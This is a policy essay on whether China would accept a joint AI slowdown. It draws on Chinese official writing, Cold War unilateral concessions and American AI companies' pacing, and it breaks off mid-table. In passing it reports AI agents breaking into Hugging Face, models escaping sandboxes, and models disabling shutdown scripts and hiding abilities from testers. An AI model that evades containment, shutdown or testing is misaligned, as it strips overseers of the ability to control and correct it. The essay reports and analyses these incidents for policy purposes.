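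The nearest substitute is what Chinese officials and scholars write for each other. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a sensible reason to use this evidence. Many warnings by Chinese scientists appear only in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, so they would be a poor way to deceive foreigners. But the warnings are still public, speakers avoid contradicting Party policy, and some may want to look farsighted.

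On November 16 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* by Qing Yuan (2026), who wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the reference to human survival is plain. Qiushi's website repeated the passage 11 days later.

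In the same article, Qing Yuan complains that certain countries have imposed repeated export controls and formed small clubs outside the United Nations. He argues that this has destroyed trust and made joint risk assessment and limits on military AI hard to achieve. The article is hard to explain for Americans who think the containment charge is a way of dismissing the danger, because it contains both the charge and a warning about the danger within a few pages.

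The remedies are much milder than the warning. An extract on Qiushi's website recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It calls for red lines but doesn't propose slowing frontier development. A writer who thought an intelligence explosion was close would presumably want something faster. Qing Yuan may think one is far off, may believe nothing better is possible while the export controls last, or may not have been allowed to go further.

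The article is therefore good evidence that people can take the danger seriously in the Party's most authoritative journal, but weak evidence of what Xi would sign. The Party press isn't consistent on the subject. In *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?*, published in a related journal in June, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that AI is a tool of production with no will of its own, and that misunderstanding this could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang also admitted that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips, and hoped that the pressure would spur Chinese innovation.

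Some commentators clearly do use the danger of AI to attack a rival country. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), published on Qiushi's website, described loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's market-led policy for paying too little attention to safety. Two months later, when the head of an American company asked for more caution, the Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. The two complaints came from different outlets and could both be sincere. But together they show the Chinese press using AI risk to criticize the United States both for going too fast and for wanting to slow down.

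### China's rules on loss of control

China began planning for loss of control over AI before American companies proposed pacing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the policy to a September 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A second version a year later added preventing loss of control as a principle. In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

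The third version of the framework came out on September 14, 2026, at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). That was two days after Amodei's essay, far too soon for such a long document to be a reply. This version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns that AI is beginning to accelerate its own progress and may outrun human control. It gives examples of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of test environments into real systems.

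The framework also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks the English translation was clearly aimed at Western readers. That may be so, but a document meant only to impress foreigners would not need so much detail, and much of the detail is guidance for Chinese developers on what to guard against.

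Of these measures, the May guidelines are the best evidence, because following them costs Chinese companies money. They are still only moderately strong evidence of fear of runaway AI, because a company needs to be able to stop a faulty agent even if the worst it can do is delete a customer's files. The Party also has its own reasons to want control. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six major AI risks in September, the first was the threat to China's political system and ideology. Official language is also hard to interpret. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) points out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A foreigner who counts how often it appears in official documents may be counting warnings about censorship.

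Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, and it has no known limit on how fast models may improve. This fits CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which describes policymakers who mostly see AI as powerful but governable. They could sincerely fear loss of control and still think good rules make a slowdown unnecessary.

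Stopping a Chinese company from training or using a dangerous model would be far stronger evidence. Outsiders might never hear of it, since regulators could give the order privately and the company would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that no such order has been given.

### A slowdown without chip controls

The most useful test would be for Washington to propose a slowdown that didn't include the chip controls and see how Beijing responded. Washington hasn't tried this, so the available evidence comes from Chinese writers who discussed slowing down when the controls weren't part of the proposal.

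One of them is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He told the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), that it would be better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush humanity into a danger it couldn't escape. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), was subtitled "Better slow than sorry". It appeared in February, seven months before the Global Times attacked Amodei for asking for something similar. Zeng's version is easier for Beijing to like because he was talking about superintelligence in general and said that advanced countries had a particular duty not to race ahead without rules.

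In September, OpenAI paused training because an agent had again escaped its test environment. Luo (2026) then wrote in the Beijing News article *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that the accidents were real and the warnings sincere, but objected that the companies asking everyone to slow down were the ones moving fastest. The article concluded that a real warning must lead to rules that treat everyone alike.

These texts suggest that much of the Chinese objection is to who proposes restraint and on what terms. This makes fear of containment a slightly better explanation than a flat refusal to slow down. But a newspaper can print a scientist's plea for caution without committing the government to anything, and officials who now cite the chip controls could find another reason to refuse if the controls were lifted. At the Hong Kong forum in December, senior figures rejected a general slowdown partly on the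 grounds that China needs to develop, an objection that would remain even if the US let China buy every chip it wanted.

### Gao Wen's offer

At the same forum, Gao Wen said he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. According to Sheehan, Gao was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI as of 2024. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that a system able to improve itself could set off an intelligence explosion, which would be catastrophic without enough countermeasures. He published it before the chip controls of October 2022 and before any American company asked for pacing, so he didn't invent his concern in response to either.

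The offer would require China to give up very little today if human-level general AI is a distant possibility, as Gao described it in 2024. The leader would probably reach the forbidden systems first, so this is a frontier-binding cap, which a trailing state should favor. But jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", so a strict rule might restrict Chinese developers fairly soon.

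The difference between a system that improves itself and one that changes its own goals matters a great deal. Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made this distinction at a conference on November 20, Guangming Online reported. He would let AI improve itself as long as it doesn't approve its own upgrades, rewrite its ultimate goals, expand its own permissions or keep acquiring resources on its own. Under a rule like his, Zhipu or an American company could continue self-training if a person approved each new version, so the race would hardly slow.

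Gao's proposal is therefore moderately good evidence that he believes in the danger, and weaker evidence that China has made a counteroffer. It is more credible than Beijing's 1963 conference proposal in one respect, because China could live with it if the Americans agreed. But like Kvitsinsky in the woods, Gao may have been speaking only for himself, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone in government had approved his remarks. The same proposal from the foreign ministry, with a way to check for forbidden systems, would be much stronger evidence.

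### If China catches up

Some Chinese commentators think their country is close to catching up. Zhou Li wrote in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (September 2026) that the gap with the United States was still narrowing, and cited a ranking that put Kimi K3 fourth of 189 models. China's objections to a slowdown haven't faded as its models have improved, but they could still reflect sincere fear of containment. A freeze hurts a trailing state most just before it catches up, because it would give up parity it had almost reached. A state that fears containment could therefore object most loudly at that point, as Deng and Yu did when they urged more tests before a ban.

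Chinese developers may also come to fear AI more once they reach the frontier. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested they might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that American companies talk about. If Chinese support for a limit grew after they caught up, it would be hard to tell whether catching up had removed their fear of containment or working at the frontier had made them more afraid of AI.

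A third possibility is that a state supports a limit because it has caught up and the limit now keeps others behind, as China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates. If the United States and China agreed on an AI cap once they were level, India could object in much the same words Beijing used in 1963.

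## Unilateral steps that changed, or failed to change, a rival's mind

A leader can find out how a rival would respond to restraint by giving something up on its own, without waiting for a treaty. How far this persuades the rival depends largely on how much the leader gives up, whether the leader can reverse the step and whether the rival can see it.

### Osgood's scheme

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a method for changing a rival's mind through unilateral steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He compared the superpowers to two men on a seesaw balanced over an abyss. When one steps outward, the other must do the same, or both will fall. They could return to the middle by small matching steps if one of them would go first.

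Osgood called his method Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state declares that it wants to reduce tension. It then announces a modest concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites the rival to reciprocate in whatever way it chooses. It continues making concessions for a while even if the rival doesn't respond. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists that move and leaves the offer open. Throughout, it keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough other forces that it can safely stop making concessions.

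Suppose a state could lose 10 units of strength and still defend itself. It could make three concessions of 1 unit each, get nothing back and stop with 7 units to spare. But a hostile state could safely make the same concessions, so they reveal little about motive. Kydd's theory of reassurance requires a step large enough to deter a hostile state from taking it, while Osgood hoped that many small steps would add up. Small steps can add up if each one makes it harder to fake peaceful intentions, as happened when Gorbachev kept extending his test moratorium.

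### Testing the scheme in a laboratory

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested GRIT by having 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against what they believed was another person. The opponent actually followed one of four programmed strategies. Under GRIT, it stated its general intent, announced its choices truthfully and retaliated somewhat when exploited. Another strategy used announcements to deceive, and a third, tit-for-tat, silently copied the participant's previous move. Both groups and individuals cooperated most with GRIT.

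A further experiment with 96 people tested whether GRIT would work even when participants were tempted to exploit it. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds, used GRIT or carried on as before in the next ten, and always cooperated in the last ten. GRIT increased cooperation even among participants who chose second, who could have exploited each concession at no risk. In another study, in which 120 people chose among six levels of cooperation, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT did not improve the results.

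The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In one experiment, an opponent first answered penalties with retaliation of varying severity, then promised cooperation. Participants who had received exactly as much punishment as they gave cooperated more at first, but the effect faded, perhaps because the opponent no longer retaliated when they exploited it. An opponent that had never retaliated did about as well overall.

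These results support the idea that clear, truthful announcements help, but they are weak evidence about how states behave, because participants saw every move immediately, knew the payoffs and risked very little. Participants also did not have to persuade a parliament or wonder whether the other side was hiding weapons.

### Kennedy in 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington that closely resembled the first steps Osgood had proposed. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and recalled its enormous losses in the Second World War. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained.

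Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the authorities soon stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's radio service. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he was ending production of strategic bombers. At the United Nations, the Soviets dropped their objection to sending observers to Yemen, and the Americans stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On August 5 they and Britain signed the treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests.

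In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a natural test of ideas like Osgood's. He argued that mostly symbolic gestures first reduced hostility, which made negotiated agreements possible. The exchange had lost momentum by late October, before Kennedy's assassination in November.

The test halt required very little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, had plenty of data to analyse and could keep testing underground. Kennedy could also have resumed atmospheric tests within months. But Moscow could easily check that he was keeping his word, because atmospheric explosions spread radioactive debris across borders.

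It is hard to say how much the speech changed Soviet minds. Before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had already agreed to hold the test ban talks in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis and his quarrel with China had given him other reasons to want a deal. The speech probably made an agreement quicker and easier for two leaders who already wanted one. It did nothing to reassure Beijing, which denounced the treaty.

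### Gorbachev's cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev's announcement to the United Nations on December 7, 1988 was a much bigger concession. He said the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000, about a tenth of the total, within two years and without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Altogether, Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. The withdrawals included assault-crossing units and their equipment, which an army needs more for attack than for defence.

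Even after these cuts, Moscow would be reasonably safe. NATO had just estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies had 51,500 tanks in Europe, compared with its own 16,424. Removing 10,000 would lower the ratio from about 3.1:1 to 2.5:1. The cuts fit Osgood's advice to keep enough strength to stop. They also meet Kydd's demand for a real sacrifice, because a Soviet government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted those divisions.

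Western observers could watch much of the withdrawal. They could use satellites to count tanks leaving their bases, and foreign journalists saw the first trains leave Hungary in April 1989. Moscow could have sent troops back, but rebuilding disbanded divisions would have taken time, and their return would have been obvious. The cuts also made it harder for Moscow to prop up Eastern Europe's Communist governments by force, and it lost that option for good when those governments fell in 1989.

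In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argues that costly signals of this kind convinced most Western leaders that the Soviet Union had become trustworthy. He credits the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the withdrawal from Afghanistan as well as the troop cuts and the release of Eastern Europe. The December speech drew a warm response. The New York Times compared Gorbachev's vision to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, and Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called the cuts the most significant step since the alliance was founded.

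But opinion had begun to change earlier. Reagan said in Moscow that spring that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era, and Margaret Thatcher declared in November that the Cold War was over. Some officials remained unconvinced after the speech. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, suggested in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be using a "peace offensive" to divide the West, and Bush ordered a long policy review before responding. In May Bush proposed that each superpower keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside its own territory.

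Gorbachev also needed to save money, so a sceptic could say he would have cut the army anyway. That weakens the cuts as evidence of goodwill, but they are still good evidence that he wasn't preparing to attack, which was what NATO most needed to know.

### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

On September 27, 1991, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including roughly 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev replied on October 5 with similar measures for artillery, short-range missiles and ships. He also promised to destroy nuclear mines and announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

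The exchange took eight days, while negotiations on the START treaty, signed that July, had taken nine years. For the exchange, neither side had to settle counting rules or get a legislature to ratify anything.

Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. Germany had reunited, and shells fired from its western half would now have landed on German soil or in newly friendly countries. The failed coup in Moscow that August also gave him a pressing reason to act, because he feared the Soviet government might lose control of thousands of small, scattered warheads. His concession would therefore help him mainly if Gorbachev reciprocated.

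The two governments gained this speed by giving up verification. They agreed on no inspections and no exact inventory, so neither could confirm how many warheads the other destroyed. American officials later complained that Russia had kept some warheads it had promised to eliminate. Destroying warheads is also harder to reverse than storing them, since stored warheads can go back to sea.

By 1991 the two leaders already trusted each other to a degree unthinkable in 1983. The exchange is good evidence that unilateral steps can move fast once rivals have some trust, but weak evidence that such steps can create trust.

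### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan tried to overcome Gorbachev's objection to the Strategic Defense Initiative by promising to share the technology. He argued that if both countries had a missile shield, neither would need to fear that the other could strike first and then block the retaliation. Gorbachev said he couldn't take this seriously. He said the United States wouldn't sell his country oil-drilling equipment, advanced machine tools or even milking machines, so sharing a missile shield would be a second American revolution.

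Reagan probably meant his offer to share the technology. He made it in public and in private, and said he would have abandoned the programme if he had thought it couldn't be shared. But he gave up nothing by making the promise in 1986, because the technology didn't exist. A later president would have had to hand it over, probably against the wishes of Congress and the military. Gorbachev had no way to check that the promise would be kept, and the export controls already in force suggested it wouldn't be.

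Osgood's method suggests that Reagan could have made a better opening by lifting the controls on some civilian equipment, which Soviet farms and oil fields would have received within months. That wouldn't have proved that a future president would share a missile shield, but it would have removed Gorbachev's best example. While Washington restricts the chips needed to build AI, Beijing can give the same reply to promises to share AI's benefits.

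### What the AI companies have given up

The American AI companies' unilateral steps are mostly recent. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its coming Astra model might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks under its safety rules. It paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to the November essay by Altman and Brockman that Constantin describes.

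Anthropic CEO Amodei wrote on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, gives the dates as November and January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

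| Step | Cost to the company | Can the company reverse it? | What Beijing can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Privacy and possible embarrassment | Yes, by ending their access | Published reports with redactions |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models help build the next | Up to two weeks of faster research per model | Yes, at any time | Only what the company or its evaluators disclose |
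| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least six weeks | It can't recover the weeks, but could train faster later | When the next model appears, though not the original schedule |
| OpenAI's pauses | Unknown | Yes, by resuming training | OpenAI's announcements |

Part of Anthropic's six-week delay may even look hostile from Beijing. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and American companies see Chinese espionage as one of the main threats to those weights. Better security also protects everyone from criminals who might steal a dangerous model, but a Chinese official could reasonably think Anthropic was guarding the lead over China as well as giving up time.

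OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence about danger than about motive. A company that only wanted to win would also stop if its models kept escaping, since another incident could hurt it far more than the delay. Altman gave a further reason in September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He said the shift to safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. The pauses might therefore convince a Chinese scientist that the loss-of-control problem is real, but not that OpenAI would accept parity with China.

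American observers doubt the companies too. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In November, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always do so and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

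### What a Chinese observer can check

Anthropic's outside evaluators are the closest thing to inspectors so far. In mid-October the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

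In November, in its first big report under this arrangement, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team worked for eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

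A reader in Beijing could take that estimate in two ways. It makes the evaluators more credible, because Anthropic let them publish something fairly damaging while it was saying that it was slowing down. But it also means that Anthropic was still speeding up compared with its past, even if it would have gone faster without the restraint Amodei describes. At twice the old pace, a six-week delay gives up what used to be about 12 weeks of progress, and the company still finishes the year far ahead of where its old pace would have taken it.

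The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also omits a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The redactions are easy to defend, since publishing the details could speed up the race. But the details would help Chinese developers too, so Anthropic has the most reason to withhold the evidence most likely to convince China. Soviet officials had a similar problem with Open Skies.

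Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published a finding in tension with Anthropic's message. He may therefore underrate METR's willingness to embarrass the company, but his point about authority still holds.

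Without the evaluators, Beijing would have to rely on indirect signs. Satellites can show that a data centre is drawing power and giving off heat, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Release dates are no clearer. Anthropic's stock market listing in November helps a little, because investors can sue over false statements that affect the share price. Inventing a delay would now be riskier for Amodei than when the company was private, though a vague statement about slowing down would still be hard to disprove.

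### From a company to a government

Even a Chinese observer who believed everything said about Anthropic's delay would learn little from it about the US government's intentions. The White House didn't order the delay, and Anthropic could have chosen it just as easily under a president who wanted to contain China as under one who wanted a treaty. Kennedy and Gorbachev had authority over the forces they restrained, but Amodei can't commit OpenAI, Google or the Commerce Department to restraint.

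A delay at one company also reduces the national lead only until a domestic competitor overtakes that company. Suppose Anthropic is at the frontier, the next American company is one month behind, and China is seven months behind. If Anthropic alone loses six weeks, the other American company overtakes it after a month, and the American lead falls from seven months to six. If that company is instead three months behind, the American lead falls by the full six weeks, to about five and a half months. In both cases, Anthropic loses a larger share of its lead over American rivals than the United States loses of its lead over China.

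Chinese analysts may still see a company's actions as a guide to national policy, partly because Beijing has more control over its own companies than Washington does. They could credit Washington for Anthropic's restraint, but they could just as easily blame Anthropic for Washington's chip controls. Amodei makes the second reading easier by supporting those controls. Mowshowitz lists the three bills he asked for in his November essay, all of which would tighten controls on chips or chipmaking equipment.

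The companies have also left out part of Osgood's method. They have announced concessions and carried some out, but they haven't invited China to respond with a specific step of its own. Their main audiences are American competitors, customers and lawmakers. Amodei's "Race to the Top", for example, relies on job candidates and markets to make other companies copy good practices. So when the Hong Kong forum Kanchwala describes rejected a slowdown days after the November essays, it was responding to a policy argument that nobody had presented to it as an offer.

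Government involvement would make such steps more informative. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Because the White House put its name to the accord, it is better evidence than Anthropic's own delay that the administration takes the danger seriously. But a company can admit auditors without slowing down, so the accord is very little evidence of whether Washington would let China catch up.

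## What terms could make a joint AI limit acceptable to China

To agree on a joint limit, the United States and China would have to decide who slows down first and by how much, what happens to the American lead, how each checks the other, what China gets in return and how either can withdraw. These terms depend on one another. China might accept a long-lasting limit if it could catch up under it, and the United States might allow that if inspectors could verify enough of what China was doing.

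### Who slows first

On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of an American pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). If Beijing reasons the same way, neither country will slow down. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

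The United States could go first without risking much. If American companies worked at half speed for four months, their lead of about seven months would shrink to five even if China carried on as before. Washington could then check whether China had done its part, for example by admitting inspectors to its largest data centres, and let the companies return to full speed if it hadn't.

A shared ceiling on capability would make such a trial unnecessary, because it would stop American companies first. It would also settle how much each side slows down. But Washington would have to trust China to stop at the same ceiling months later, after China had already received most of the benefit.

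### Permanent second place

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think the American lead is the main obstacle. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they had called international collaboration the rational American response to China's progress.

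Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing in which the columnist told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but it suggests that Cold War arms control, which Americans tend to cite as a success, can remind Chinese officials of a rival that negotiated and then collapsed.

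American officials are just as unwilling to give up their lead in AI. The day after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A deal may be possible because, under a ceiling, China could eventually train models as good as the best American ones while the United States kept perhaps five times as much computing power to run them. Beijing could then claim parity and Washington a lead. Whether that would satisfy either government depends on how much the extra computing power is worth when both have equally good models, which nobody knows yet.

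### Threatening to throttle Chinese AI

Goldstein and Salib argue that Washington should be prepared to threaten throttling, meaning tighter trade restrictions that would slow Chinese AI, to push China toward a mutual deal. Under that deal, which their subtitle summarizes as "Trade Throttling for Pacing", China would agree to pace its development and the United States would give up the throttling.

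The obvious objection is that the threat to cut off China's chips looks exactly like containment, since a leader who wanted only to hold China back would make it too. Their behavior would differ only after China signed, when a sincere leader would leave trade alone and one seeking containment would find a new reason to restrict it.

This doubt also makes the threat less effective. If China refuses the deal, it suffers the throttling. If it signs, it may suffer the throttling anyway. So:

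pressure from the threat = harm from throttling × (1 − chance of throttling after signing)

If throttling would do 20 units of harm and Beijing sees a 10 percent chance of it even if it signs, the threat adds 18 units of pressure to sign. If Beijing thinks the chance is 80 percent, the threat adds only 4. Making the threat harsher doesn't help much if China expects to be punished whether or not it signs.

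China has reason to put the chance fairly high. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators were predicting that Washington would tighten its controls further. The Commerce Department tightened them on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met, apparently without asking for anything on AI safety in return. Jake Sullivan, who shaped the original controls under President Biden, said that they "should not be up for negotiation", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). A future administration that agreed with him would not offer to ease the controls in exchange for a limit on AI.

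The Trump administration has been more willing to bargain. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how, in August 2025, the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after first asking for 20. A Chinese official could conclude that the controls are negotiable, though so far Washington has lifted them in exchange for money and trade concessions, not safety.

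China can make threats too. It answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics factories need, and at the September 2026 summit Washington was still trying to get shipments back to normal. American pressure may also weaken. Rhodium Group expects strict American controls to matter much less by 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows strongly.

The objection is therefore strong against a new threat but weaker against an offer to lift existing controls. Those controls already hurt China, so lifting them would improve its position without any further hostile act. Congress could make the offer more believable by passing a law that would end named controls once inspectors confirmed that China was complying. A president could still ask for new controls, but would have to do so publicly and against an existing law.

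### What China could receive

China would probably ask for more access to chips. Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University, noted in May that the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly coordinating talks on AI, and expected the dialogue to cover export controls. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to close the gap with the US. At the only such talks under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. China may have done this because it cared little about safety, or because it thought the controls made any safety deal unfair.

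Permission to buy chips may be worth less to China than it was. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cited reports of Chinese orders for more than 2 million Nvidia H200 chips, but in November Bessent described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own supply. If Beijing is steering companies toward domestic chips, it would value chipmaking machines more than finished chips. Washington would find the machines much harder to offer, because a factory using them would keep producing chips after a deal collapsed.

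AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of the chips China makes itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power instead of the largest possible one. China would get more chips but would be agreeing to stay behind. It might accept having less computing power if it could reach parity in models.

Chips are a risky reward for restraint, because a country would need them to break the agreement. Washington could reduce the risk by releasing them in instalments, one after each successful round of inspections, and only to data centres that inspectors can visit.

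Sharing safety research carries less risk. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest work on alignment and control, and argues that the United States might benefit from doing so even if China didn't publish its own. Chinese developers could build the methods into their open models, which would make those models safer for everyone. But if the United States should publish anyway, China has no reason to give up anything in return. Some of this research also makes models more useful, so publishing it could help Chinese competitors a little.

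The United States could easily offer China access to American models, but it could withdraw that access just as easily, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed. A Chinese hospital that relied on the models could lose access with the next order. Beijing also blocks ChatGPT for its own public, so it may not want broad access. It might prefer a share of the results, such as drugs or crop varieties developed with American AI, which the United States couldn't take back.

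### Delayed deadlines and a fund

The Montreal Protocol combined compensation, delay and the threat of trade restrictions. Governments signed it in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals, and poorer countries also wanted refrigerators. The treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year delay their cuts by ten years.

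China and India still stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members agreed in London to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years and would get up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the fund's committee, and neither group can outvote the other.

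Rich countries stopped using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, while developing countries had until 2010. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production, and China finished in 2007, more than two years early. The fund has kept growing, and its members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

From 1990, the treaty also barred members from importing the chemicals from non-members. This was a kind of throttling, but the rule applied to every non-member, the treaty stated it in advance, and a country could escape it by joining. American chip controls single out China and give it no comparable way to escape them.

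A ceiling on AI capability would work like a delayed deadline, since China would reach it about seven months after the United States. That delay would be safe only if the ceiling was safe. Developing countries did limited extra damage by emitting CFCs for a few more years, but a second country that reached a dangerous level of AI could cause the accident the treaty was meant to prevent.

Money would also be less effective in securing a limit on AI. The fund could pay for a substitute that kept food just as cold, but there is no substitute to buy for being ahead in AI. China is also the leader's closest rival, unlike most of the countries the fund helped. The precedent is better evidence that China will accept a different timetable and a vote over the money than that money could buy its restraint.

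The Montreal Protocol also shows the value of being able to detect cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

### What inspectors could check

Leicht and Singer call verification research "nascent" and say that researchers don't yet know what is technically possible. Almost 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for better tools. The table lists the main checks that researchers have proposed and gives a rough judgement of each.

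| What inspectors would check | How well it could work | What the host would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at declared sites | Well, with visits and constant monitoring | Its capacity and where its chips came from |
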